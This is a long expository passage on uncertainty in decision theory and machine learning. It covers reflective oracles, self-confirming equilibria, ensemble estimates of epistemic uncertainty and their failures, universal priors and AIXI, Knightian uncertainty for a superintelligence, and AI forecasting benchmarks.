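Leike and colleagues looked for a large class of strategies that contains its own best responses. This is hard because a player usually needs more computing power than the opponents it predicts, and two players can't each have more than the other. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) points out that if each player simulates the other, neither simulation ever finishes.

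A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that programs can ask whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. It returns "yes" if the probability is higher than p and "no" if it is lower, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. The program in question may itself consult the oracle.

A program can query an oracle about whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A fixed answer of "yes" or "no" would be false. The oracle can be consistent only by answering "yes" half the time, so that the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. Randomizing would also make an accurate forecast possible in the reversed bank run. If the central bank used a random signal to decide whether to lend, and lent half the time, the chance of a run would be 0.5 and a forecast of 0.5 would be accurate.

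Leike and colleagues use such an oracle to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable one, along with the best responses to a wide range of priors over the class. The oracle isn't computable, but a program can approximate it more and more closely, though it can't compute how close the approximation is. When the players don't know the game either, a Bayesian player may never learn to act well, because it avoids actions that might do permanent damage and so never finds out about them. Players who use Thompson sampling do come close to equilibrium. They draw a hypothesis at random according to their credences and act on it for a while.

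In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues note that this didn't quite solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerned ordinary Bayesian players in a known game. They prove that such players also converge to approximate equilibrium, and they build an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) obtains a grain of truth both with reflective oracles and with a new variant, the "reflective universal inductor".

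These results don't contradict the impossibility theorems. Foster and Young draw the payoffs from a continuous range, so any countable list of games has probability zero, and Wyeth and colleagues' players consider only countably many games. The class seems to satisfy all of Nachbar's conditions except the one about deterministic versions, since a strategy that relies on the oracle's random answers may have no deterministic version in the class.

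Because all the players consult the same oracle, they agree on a good deal before the first round. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more likely to output 1, then does what the oracle predicts. "Always yes", "always no" and "yes half the time" are all consistent answers, just as 0.1 and 0.9 were both accurate forecasts of a run. The oracle fixes one answer for all the players. Nachbar hoped a theory of learning would explain this kind of agreement. The construction also needs unlimited computing power, which *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers its main limitation.

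### Sticking with what has been tested

People can also settle into a stable pattern without learning to predict what would happen outside it. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each person's action is best given their beliefs, and their beliefs fit the data those actions produce. The beliefs may still be wrong about actions nobody takes.

Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, show that such patterns multiply when players dislike acting on unknown probabilities. In their main example, a player can take a safe payoff or enter one of two guessing games against opponents from a large population. With a safe payoff of 1.2, the options are:

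| Option | If the guess is right | If the guess is wrong | Expected payoff of the better guess, under any single credence | Worst case for either guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe payoff | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Low-stakes game | 2 | 1 | at least 1.5 | 1 |
| High-stakes game | 4 | 0 | at least 2 | 0 |

A player with a sharp credence never takes the safe payoff, because one of the two guesses in the high-stakes game is always worth at least 2. A player who judges by the worst case takes the safe payoff, learns nothing about how the opponents play, and has the same reason to take it next time. A player with a milder dislike of unknown probabilities can get stuck in the low-stakes game. After years of play, they know it is worth 1.5 on average, but they still don't know the probabilities in the high-stakes game.

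Battigalli and colleagues prove that the set of self-confirming equilibria can only grow as this aversion increases. Their example excludes randomizing, though. A player who guessed by tossing a fair coin would average 2 in the high-stakes game no matter how the opponents played. Someone who valued that average in full would have no reason to stay out.

Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, ask whether experimenting would free such a person. Their decision maker cares about the future and experiments in order to learn. Behaviour and beliefs still converge to a self-confirming equilibrium, as long as at least one model the decision maker considers eventually predicts the observed results as well as the true model does. In problems with a single uncertain action, a decision maker who is more averse to ambiguity stops experimenting sooner.

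One of their examples is a seller who knows that 90% of customers will pay a low price. At a high price, either 80% will buy or nobody will. If the profit on a sale is 1 at the low price and 2 at the high price, the low price earns 0.9 per customer, and the high price earns either 1.6 or nothing. A patient seller who thinks the two cases equally likely should try the high price. The first attempt costs 0.1 in expected profit but has a 40% chance of producing a sale, which would prove that the high price works. A seller who judges by the worst case never tries it, so this seller's credence about the high price stays the same even after selling to a million customers at the low price.

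A few trials at the high price would resolve this imprecision. Battigalli and colleagues note that people who are averse to unknown probabilities will typically pay more than others to have the uncertainty removed. But this seller has nobody to buy the information from, and can get it only by charging the high price, which they are trying to avoid.

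## Epistemic uncertainty in neural networks as data and models grow

The agents considered so far keep a credal set and condition every member of it. A neural network instead learns by adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) until its forecasts fit the data, and once trained it gives one probability for each outcome. Researchers usually obtain several networks and treat the disagreement among their forecasts as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge and that more information could remove.

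### Measuring disagreement

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data but from different random starting weights, and usually with the data in a different order. Bayesian methods instead put a prior over the weights and condition it on the data. Nobody can do this exactly for a large network, so these methods approximate the result. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, makes many predictions with a single network, switching off a different random part of it each time.

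The usual measure of disagreement relies on entropy, which expresses how unpredictable an outcome is. An event with probability p has an entropy of −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p), measured in nats. This is 0 when the outcome is certain and 0.693 when p is 0.5. For any group of networks,

entropy of the average forecast = average entropy of the forecasts + mutual information.

The average entropy is the unpredictability that would remain if you knew which network to trust, and researchers call it aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information is how much that knowledge would reduce your uncertainty on average, and it is the standard estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Here is the split for three pairs of networks:

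| Forecasts of the two networks | Entropy of the average forecast | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.500 | 0.468 | 0.032 |

The first two pairs of networks have the same average forecast, but only the second pair's forecasts differ from each other. The zero in the first row would be correct if both networks had learned that a coin is fair, but two networks that had learned nothing and gave every event a probability of 0.5 would also score zero.

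### How far an ensemble resembles a credal set

Most methods treat the forecasts of an ensemble's networks as draws from a probability distribution over possible forecasts. *probly* (2026) describes credal sets as an alternative. The simplest way to get a credal set from an ensemble is the "credal wrapper", which uses the lowest and highest forecasts as the lower and upper probabilities. If two networks forecast 0.9 and 0.1, the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9.

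A deep ensemble resembles a credal set, whose members represent different opinions that the evidence doesn't rule out. But the ensemble's members share their data, architecture and training objective, and differ only in random choices that nobody regards as opinions. The mutual information also weights every network equally, whereas a credal set has no weights.

Credal Bayesian networks come closer. The version in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) trains ten Bayesian networks with different priors, all centred on zero weights, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 3. The credal set consists of the ten resulting forecasts and all their mixtures. Even these priors begin with only limited disagreement, which exact conditioning would eventually remove, since a finite list of priors that rule out the same events always merges.

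### The effect of more data

For simple models, epistemic uncertainty shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of data. If an agent with a flat prior over a coin's bias sees 60 heads in 100 tosses, the entropy of the next toss is about 0.67, of which 0.005 is epistemic. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the epistemic part is 0.0005.

Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, derive the same rate for linear regression and look for a similar pattern in neural networks. In one set of experiments, they trained image classifiers on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Disagreement usually followed a power law, falling by the same percentage with each doubling of the data. But that percentage varied unpredictably with the architecture, training method and way of estimating uncertainty. They conclude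 that even very large datasets typically leave some epistemic uncertainty that matters.

Disagreement rose with more data in one case, when Rosso and colleagues combined dropout with a training method that seeks weights that can change slightly with little effect on the network's errors. It stayed flat in another, when they fine-tuned a language model called Phi-2 on growing amounts of new data. They suspect that the enormous dataset used in Phi-2's original training had already reduced its measured uncertainty so far that the new data made no visible difference.

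In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and used disagreement among the networks to measure epistemic uncertainty. With more than about a thousand training images, disagreement fell as the data grew, as theory predicts, but below a thousand it rose with more data. In that lower range, disagreement also failed to separate the images that the ensemble classified correctly from those it got wrong, so low disagreement there doesn't mean that the networks have learned a lot.

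### The effect of larger models

Fellaji and Pennerath expected epistemic uncertainty to grow with the number of weights, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. They expected it to peak in large networks with little data. On CIFAR-10, disagreement between predictions was low in that region, which they call the "epistemic uncertainty hole". On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, disagreement was lower for larger networks at every amount of data. Both ensembles and dropout showed these effects, and accuracy did not fall as the networks grew.

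Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, repeated the digit experiment with ensembles of ten networks of increasing width. The members of an ensemble should disagree more about unfamiliar images, so Kirsch compared the ensemble's mutual information on digits and on pictures of clothing. The last column below gives the probability that a random clothing picture has higher mutual information than a random digit.

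| Width of the networks | Extra mutual information on clothing | Chance of ranking clothing above a digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.188 | 0.824 |
| 8× | 0.144 | 0.842 |
| 32× | 0.099 | 0.847 |
| 128× | 0.100 | 0.848 |

The extra disagreement nearly halves, yet the ranking improves slightly. The widest networks are therefore at least as good at identifying unfamiliar images, but their scores make those images look much less uncertain.

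Rosso and colleagues found that whether estimated epistemic uncertainty rises with model size can depend on the estimator. When they increased the size of an image classifier from 12 million to 60 million weights, the estimate rose under one approximate Bayesian method but not under dropout. In vision transformers, another type of image classifier, the dropout estimate fell slowly with size.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) report the most detailed results for language models in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They made 72 comparisons among public models and trained small models that predict text one character at a time. Their main measure of disagreement is how much better an ensemble's pooled forecast performs than its members' forecasts do on average. Mutual information showed similar trends. A tenfold increase in model size reduced disagreement by only about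 17% to 37%, and more data had even less effect. In the character models, disagreement changed little after about the first 25 bytes of text per weight.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divide a model's avoidable error into a part that pooling an ensemble's predictions removes and a part that all the ensemble's members share. No measure of disagreement can detect the shared part. In one family of models, a tenfold increase in size cut disagreement by about 31% and shared error by about 42%, so disagreement accounted for a growing share of the avoidable error that remained. The size of this share depends on an estimate of how unpredictable text is, which nobody knows exactly. Still, the result makes "collapse" a poor description of what happens in language models, because their disagreement falls more slowly than their shared error as they grow.

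### Disagreement that falls without new evidence

We can separate the effect of evidence from other effects by holding the data fixed and changing something else, such as the size of the network. If disagreement then falls, new evidence can't be the reason, although a larger network may have learned more from the same data.

Kirsch explains the collapse as an effect of averaging, with no learning involved. Suppose a training method produces networks of which half give some event a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1. The mutual information is 0.368, as for the pair in the earlier table. If we average the networks in random groups of 100 and treat each group as a single model, the groups' forecasts cluster around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The mutual information between groups is then only about 0.003, even though the networks within each group disagree as much as before.

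The averaging also changes decisions. If a ticket costs 70 cents and pays 1 dollar when the event happens, half of the networks assign the event a probability high enough to justify buying it, but practically every group's average is too low. A collection of such groups is therefore effectively sharp for this decision, without any additional data.

Kirsch proves that disagreement between groups disappears as the groups grow, and conjectures that a wide network acts like such a group internally. In support, Kirsch searched a single wide digit classifier and found ten smaller networks inside it that disagreed almost as much as separately trained ones. But the search rewarded differences between them, so it shows that networks with diverse forecasts can be extracted from the wide network, not that averaging caused the collapse in uncertainty. Kirsch acknowledges that the mechanism is unproven.

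Shortcuts in building an ensemble also reduce disagreement among its models. Training one model part of the way, then continuing from it several times with the remaining data in different orders, takes less compute than training each model separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that models which share the first half of their training lose about 63% of the disagreement that fully separate models would show, and that those which share the first 90% lose about 82%. Training only small add-on modules, a common way to adapt a language model, reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four. The final models have seen the same text in every case, so a narrow range of forecasts may result from a shortcut used to save compute.

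### Networks that agree on the data and differ elsewhere

Networks can fit the same data equally well and still behave differently under new conditions. If every pneumonia X-ray in the training data comes from one hospital, one network may learn to detect the disease while another learns to recognise that hospital's scanner. Both do well on test images from the same sources, but their predictions differ at a new hospital. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification and demonstrated it in several fields, including medical imaging and language processing.

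An ensemble can expose the problem if its members happen to learn different things. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement could be several times higher on specialised material, such as chess games and computer-checked proofs. In Fellaji and Pennerath's experiments with CIFAR-10, however, large networks trained on little data disagreed less about photographs of house numbers, which were not in their training data, than about ordinary test images. In these cases, using disagreement to detect the unfamiliar photographs was worse than guessing.

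The members of an ensemble can also agree completely about something they have no evidence on. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two regions. All the training data come from the first, where every label is a fair coin toss. In the second, a hidden switch sets the probability of a positive label to either 0.9 or 0.1, and the two settings are equally likely. The epistemic uncertainty about a label there is 0.368 nats, and data from the first region can never reduce it. A credal set with one member for each setting would keep its interval of 0.1 to 0.9 however much of that data accumulated.

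The best single forecast for the second region is 0.5, so every successfully trained network gives that forecast. When Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem, their mutual information fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the correct value stayed at 0.368. Anyone who took the ensemble's narrow range of forecasts as knowledge would conclude that labels in the second region are fair coin tosses, which is false under both settings of the switch.

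A single label from the second region reduces the uncertainty to 0.146, and ten labels bring it below 0.01 on average. Young therefore distinguishes between uncertainty that more of the same data would remove and uncertainty that only data from another source would remove. An ensemble's score doesn't show which kind is present, just as observational records that fit two causal explanations equally well can't show whether a treatment works.

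### Language models that make the same mistakes

An ensemble of language models from different companies may be less diverse than their separate development suggests, since the models learn from much of the same text and often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models frequently choose the same answer when both are wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, did so on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more similar errors, which suggests that progress won't by itself make a group of models more diverse.

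*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example with 15 models. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right about as often.

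Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The typical correlation among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate forecasters reduces the variance of the error by only 15% if their errors have a correlation of 0.77, compared with 67% if their errors are independent.

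Some of this correlation may be harmless. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, even two perfect forecasters have correlated errors, because both give an unlikely event a low probability and are far off when it happens. Given the comparison with human forecasters, this effect probably doesn't explain the whole figure. It explains none of the correlation on the law questions, because their answers were already fixed.

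Disagreement between models can still help detect epistemic uncertainty. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares a model's answers with each other and with the answers of separately trained models of similar size. The method reports high epistemic uncertainty when the model's answers resemble each other more than they resemble the other models' answers. This can catch a mistake that a model repeats confidently, as long as the other models don't make it too.

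### Criticisms of the estimators, and replies

Some methods avoid ensembles by training one network to report its own epistemic uncertainty. In evidential deep learning, the network outputs a distribution over possible forecasts. Young cites a 2022 proof by Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman that minimizing a loss does not reward a network for reporting this distribution faithfully.

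The two-network example shows why this is difficult. One report is "the chance is 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability", and another is "the chance is exactly 0.5". Both give a positive label a probability of 0.5, so a single label is no evidence for one report over the other. Two labels for the same input could be evidence, because they would match 82% of the time under the first report and 50% under the second, but training data rarely include more than one label per input.

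Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, argue that the uncertainty measures these methods produce may show which of two inputs is more uncertain but have no absolute meaning. Shen, Ryu, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, add that the reported uncertainty may not disappear even with infinite data. This is the opposite of collapse, but again the training method determines the number. As a remedy, they propose accounting for uncertainty about the model itself, which requires more computation.

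Ensembles can underestimate epistemic uncertainty. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) trained ten networks to estimate a curve and the random noise around it. Where the curve was hard to learn, all ten made a similar error. The data there contained almost no noise, but the ensemble classified the error as noise and gave a low estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The researchers also trained networks on 20 fresh datasets, with ten random starts for each. Predictions varied more across these networks than within the ensemble, whose members had all seen the same data.

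They recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. That is sensible when shared error is the main danger, but not always safe. Young shows that in linear models with more weights than data points, doubling the scale of the random starting weights quadruples the variance of an ensemble's forecasts where the data don't determine them. If the scale is large enough, the ensemble overestimates uncertainty. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) likewise finds that the variance of such ensembles differs from established notions of uncertainty.

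Kirsch defends mutual information as a measure of how much uncertainty further data could remove, and notes that it works well for choosing which examples to label next. He says this requires only that training responds to new data in an approximately Bayesian way. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues add that their measure of disagreement equals the actual reduction in error from pooling. In their larger public models, it was also better than a single model's entropy at predicting where the model differed from a stronger one.

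These replies support using disagreement to rank questions by how uncertain the model is. A credal set must also have the right width, because the width determines whether all its members favour the same action. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines networks that predict a robot's movements. At a horizon of 100, intervals from separately trained networks should have contained the true value 68% of the time but contained it only 15% of the time. The most successful correction scaled the interval by a separate factor for each horizon. Even this correction worked in only 17 of 36 cases when the model had never seen the test episodes.

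## Would a data-rich superintelligence still face Knightian uncertainty?

Today's ensembles often give intervals that are too narrow because of how people train the networks, but later systems may not have this fault. If a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) had all the data anyone could collect, would it still lack a well-grounded probability for some questions?

Knightian uncertainty is named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for cases where people can work out a probability, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records of similar cases, as insurers do. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unlike any others for either method to work. The book has influenced theories of entrepreneurship ever since, according to Townsend, Hunt and Rady in *Chance, probability, and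 uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*. In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists John Kay and Mervyn King discuss situations in which people can't describe the possible outcomes well enough to give them probabilities. For example, a hospital planner in 1900 couldn't have given a probability to a computer virus shutting down the wards, because nobody had the concept of a computer virus.

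### Unpredictable but sharp

A process can be impossible to predict without being uncertain in Knight's sense. For example, one process starts with a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly doubles it, keeping only the fractional part. The process is chaotic because each step doubles any error in the starting value. An agent that knows the start to within a millionth can follow the number for about 20 steps. Much further ahead, it can't predict better than chance whether the number will be above ½.

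Yet its credence becomes precise. Suppose the agent's credal set has two members that disagree about the part of the starting value it couldn't measure. One has a density that rises linearly from zero across the remaining range, and the other has a density that falls linearly to zero. For the first step the agent can't foresee, the first member gives a probability of 0.75 that the value is above ½, and the second gives 0.25. For the next step the probabilities are 0.625 and 0.375, and by the tenth they are 0.5005 and 0.4995. So a superintelligence that knew the relevant physics might be unable to forecast the weather on a day next year and still have a precise probability of rain.

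### A prior over every program

The strongest argument that data would make such a system's credences precise comes from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s and 1970s. Solomonoff proposed considering every hypothesis that a computer could use to make forecasts, and favouring those with short programs.

Suppose the data are an endless series of zeros and ones. Let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates the probabilities of a process μ. A universal prior gives each such process a weight of 2^−K(μ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The agent's forecast is the weighted average of the processes' forecasts, and the agent updates the weights by conditioning as data arrive.

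If the data really come from μ, the expected squared differences between the agent's forecasts and μ's, added up over the whole endless series, come to at most

(ln 2 / 2) × K(μ).

The proof is short:

1. The average includes μ with a weight of 2^−K(μ), so it gives any series at least 2^−K(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities therefore never exceeds K(μ) × ln 2.
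2. The expected value of that logarithm is the sum, over all the forecasts, of the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between μ's forecast and the agent's.
3. The squared difference between two forecasts is at most half their divergence (Pinsker's inequality), which gives the bound.

For a process with a 1,000-bit program, the bound is about 347. A forecast that is off by 0.1 adds the square of that error, 0.01, to the total, so the agent should expect at most about 35,000 errors that large, however long the series.

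K(μ), the length of the shortest program for μ, depends on the programming language, but only by a bounded amount. If a translator of c bits lets each of two languages run the other's programs, K(μ) differs between them by at most c bits, and the two priors differ by a factor of at most 2^c. Neither prior rules out anything that the other allows, so by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem they merge as data accumulate. A credal set built from a finite list of languages merges as a whole. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, accept that prediction works in this sense for any choice of language.

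No computer can calculate K(μ) in general, so a real system could only approximate a universal prior. But a superintelligence might approximate it well, and the result is far more than most priors provide.

### No limit on the constant

The factor 2^c is finite for any two languages but has no upper limit over all of them. Suppose one hypothesis says that emeralds are always green, and another that they are green until the end of 2030 and blue afterwards. In an ordinary language the second might take 30 more bits to state, which puts the odds at about a billion to one in favour of green. But somebody could design a language with the switch to blue built in, so that removing it takes 30 extra bits and the odds are about a billion to one in favour of blue.

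Every green emerald observed before 2031 is equally probable under both hypotheses, so no number of them changes either figure. Solomonoff's bound holds in both languages, but it limits only the total error, not when the error occurs. If the credal set contains the priors from all languages, the probability that the first emerald of 2031 will be green ranges from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so strange languages cause belief inertia just as stubborn priors do.

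A defender of universal priors can reply that the agent must choose its language before it sees the data, and that a language built around blue emeralds takes a long program to describe. Both points are fair, but the length of that program also depends on the language it is written in, so the reply works only if we already know which languages are ordinary. Leike and Hutter mention an attempt to find a natural starting point and say that no answer is in sight.

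The agent could set a cap, as with s. If it admits only languages within 10 bits of some reference language, each hypothesis can gain or lose at most 10 bits, and the odds on green stay at 1,000 to 1 or better. This seems sensible, but the data don't determine the cap or the reference language.

### When the agent also acts

A bad choice of language does more harm to an agent that acts. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI puts a universal prior over all the environments a program could simulate and picks the actions with the highest expected future reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

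A "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow almost any policy. The construction starts with a policy that a program could carry out, such as always pressing the left button, and defines a trap environment around it. While the agent follows the policy, the environment behaves as an ordinary universal prior predicts, but after the first deviation it gives zero reward forever. The dogmatic prior mixes this environment with the ordinary prior in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is small.

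While the agent presses left, the trap and the ordinary prior give the same probability to everything it sees, so the ratio of their weights never changes. If ε is 0.1, the agent's probability for the trap stays at 0.91. Pressing right can then be worth at most 0.09, even if it is certain to earn the maximum reward under the ordinary prior. As long as pressing left is worth more than 0.1 under the ordinary prior, the agent never tries anything else.

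If an agent kept pressing left, a credal set containing both priors would give precise predictions about its future, but the predictions about pressing right would stay imprecise. A billion more observations of pressing left wouldn't change this, for the same reason that the cautious seller learned nothing about the high price. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, proves a version of the theorem that also holds when the class of environments doesn't contain the agent's own mixture.

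An adversary chooses these priors, so the theorem doesn't show that a sensible language would trap an agent. Leike and Hutter also point out that extra exploration, or optimism about untried actions, can reduce the problem. But exploring means taking an action that may look disastrous under the agent's own prior, so the decision to explore can't rest on that prior alone.

### Questions that need thought instead of data

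Some uncertainty remains only because the reasoning is unfinished. People and AI systems can be uncertain about a theorem, but a credal set can't represent that uncertainty, because every probability function in it gives logical truths a probability of 1. More computation can remove this kind of uncertainty without any new observations.

This happened on a large scale in 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recounts that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in September and had solved hundreds of other important problems by October.

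Much of what now looks like Knightian uncertainty may come from our limited ability to reason from the evidence we have. An economist who can't say how a new tax would affect employment may already have the necessary facts but be unable to work out what they imply. A superintelligence might be able to. But more reasoning can't help where the facts fit two answers equally well, as when hospital records fit two explanations of why treated patients recover more often.

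### Would an ideal agent have a single prior?

In *Should you go with your best guess?*, Anthony DiGiovanni defends imprecise beliefs for people. An appendix, written mostly by Jesse Clifton, is about whether an ideal agent would need them too. This agent makes no logical mistakes and can calculate the expected value of any policy, but it still needs a prior. The appendix discusses principles that might select exactly one.

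The principle of indifference doesn't settle which precise credences to have, because the result depends on which quantity you spread your credence evenly over. In an example by Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre. The probability that a cube's side is at most half a metre is 1/2 if you spread your credence evenly over lengths, 1/4 if you spread it over the areas of the faces, and 1/8 if you spread it over volumes. Clifton and DiGiovanni consider applying the principle only to the most basic quantities in a theory, such as the initial states of particles. That might help, but it's hard to see how to spread credence evenly over possible laws of nature.

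Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories, is hard to apply when simplicity has several dimensions. A physics with 17 kinds of particle and four forces may be simpler or more complex than one with 25 kinds and three forces, and there is no obvious way to weigh particles against forces. Universal priors provide a way, but only after the agent has chosen a language, and several languages may seem equally natural. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that the best principles may well leave a set of priors instead of a single one.

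This argument seems right about the prior, but it doesn't show that the imprecision would last. Suppose two natural languages assign odds to the same pair of hypotheses, and those odds differ by 30 bits, a factor of about a billion. If the hypotheses are that a coin's bias is 0.50 and that it is 0.51, about 100,000 tosses provide enough evidence to match that factor, and a superintelligence could easily collect them. If the hypotheses differ only in their predictions for after 2100, no observation before then reduces the difference. So the argument is strong for the far future but weak for most of what a system could soon observe.

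DiGiovanni is mainly interested in the far future. His example is whether a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He imagines a credence of 0.45 to 0.65 that it would. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.1 moves this range to 0.47 to 0.67, which still includes 0.5. The factor must exceed 1.22 for the whole range to lie above 0.5. An agent with a sharp credence of 0.5 would change its verdict on any evidence that shifted the odds, however slightly.

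Moderate imprecision about each step in a chain can also produce much greater imprecision about the outcome. If five things must happen in turn for an action to help, and each has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 given the ones before, the action's probability of helping ranges from 0.17 to 0.59. If the action could do equal harm through another chain of the same kind, the agent may not know whether it is good or bad on balance.

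Unforeseen possibilities are another obstacle for any physical system. A universal prior includes every computable hypothesis, but a physical system can consider only some of them. Its world may also contain other systems as complex as itself, whose strategies it can't list in full. If those systems react to its forecasts, it may confirm beliefs that would have been false if it had published a different forecast.

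### How precise Bayesians reply

DiGiovanni quotes a passage in which Nate Soares says that a Bayesian with limited abilities can already do what advocates of Knightian uncertainty recommend. It can look for new hypotheses, expect some surprises and widen its error bars while using a single probability function. For unforeseen possibilities, it can reserve some probability for "something else".

This is good practical advice, but conditioning also needs the probability of the evidence given "something else". Suppose an agent gives its best theory a credence of 0.95 and reserves 0.05 for "something else", then sees evidence that had a probability of 0.01 under the theory. If the evidence also had a probability of 0.01 under "something else", the reserve stays at 0.05. If that probability was 0.5, the reserve rises to 0.72. The agent has to make this number up, because nobody can work out what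 an unspecified hypothesis predicts.

Others reply that an agent has to act, and that its choice shows which odds it accepts. DiGiovanni answers that a guess made under pressure may not reflect what someone believes. An agent that can't rank two policies by their total effects can also choose between them on other grounds, such as a duty to address present wrongs. These points answer the claim about belief, but an observer might be unable to tell such an agent from one with a sharp credence by its choices.

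Another objection is that sets are arbitrary too, since there is no clear reason to choose 0.45 to 0.65 over 0.42 to 0.66. DiGiovanni admits that the boundaries are vague and claims only that a set is less arbitrary than a single number. The two sides disagree less here than they seem to, since neither expects the evidence alone to determine which credences to hold.

The best-supported reply is that people who forecast with exact numbers do better than chance, even in murky subjects like geopolitics. DiGiovanni doubts that this carries over to the far future, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' accuracy declined towards chance at about five years out.

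### The debate in management theory

Management scholars have been asking a similar question about companies. Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025) take it up in *Are the Futures Computable?* because new ventures increasingly use AI to gather and analyse information and to automate decisions. If Knight was right that entrepreneurs earn profits by bearing uncertainty, it matters whether AI can turn that uncertainty into risk. Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) responded with a commentary titled *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty*.

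Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that AI is backward-looking and imitative, while people can form theories that go beyond the existing data and then intervene in the world to test them. Their example is heavier-than-air flight, and they call such gaps between what the data support and what someone believes "data-belief asymmetries." AI's work in mathematics in 2026 is hard to reconcile with the claim that it only imitates. But proofs need no new data, and Felin and Holweg are right that some beliefs can't become well-grounded until someone runs an experiment, though their argument doesn't show that a human must run it.

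Weiser and von Krogh's *Artificial intelligence and radical uncertainty* describes how AI can help people who face radical uncertainty, for instance by scanning the environment, suggesting unusual options and modelling scenarios. This help could be valuable even if no one ever assigns probabilities to the scenarios.

### What AI forecasters can do so far

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events such as elections and wars. Several AI systems' scores are now statistically indistinguishable from theirs on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Half of the benchmark's question types come from data series such as share prices, and AI systems caught up on these in May 2026. The rest come from prediction markets and forecasting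 platforms and often concern one-off events. In July, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on these questions too.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, and because few of the questions involve truly novel situations or sparse data. AI systems may also be copying market prices. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had beaten the price it was shown, after correcting for multiple tests. Those forecasters included the superforecasters' median, so the result doesn't favour the humans either.

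A live contest avoids the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a gap far too small to be significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, credits much of this success to research. In half an hour, an AI forecaster can do a week's worth of human analysis, and it can base nearly every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened. So even a "unique" event often breaks down into parts with plenty of comparable cases, which is a point against reading Knight too broadly. Old cases do lose their value, though. One benchmark cited in *AI forecasting in 2026* found that models' performance on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years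 as their training data aged.

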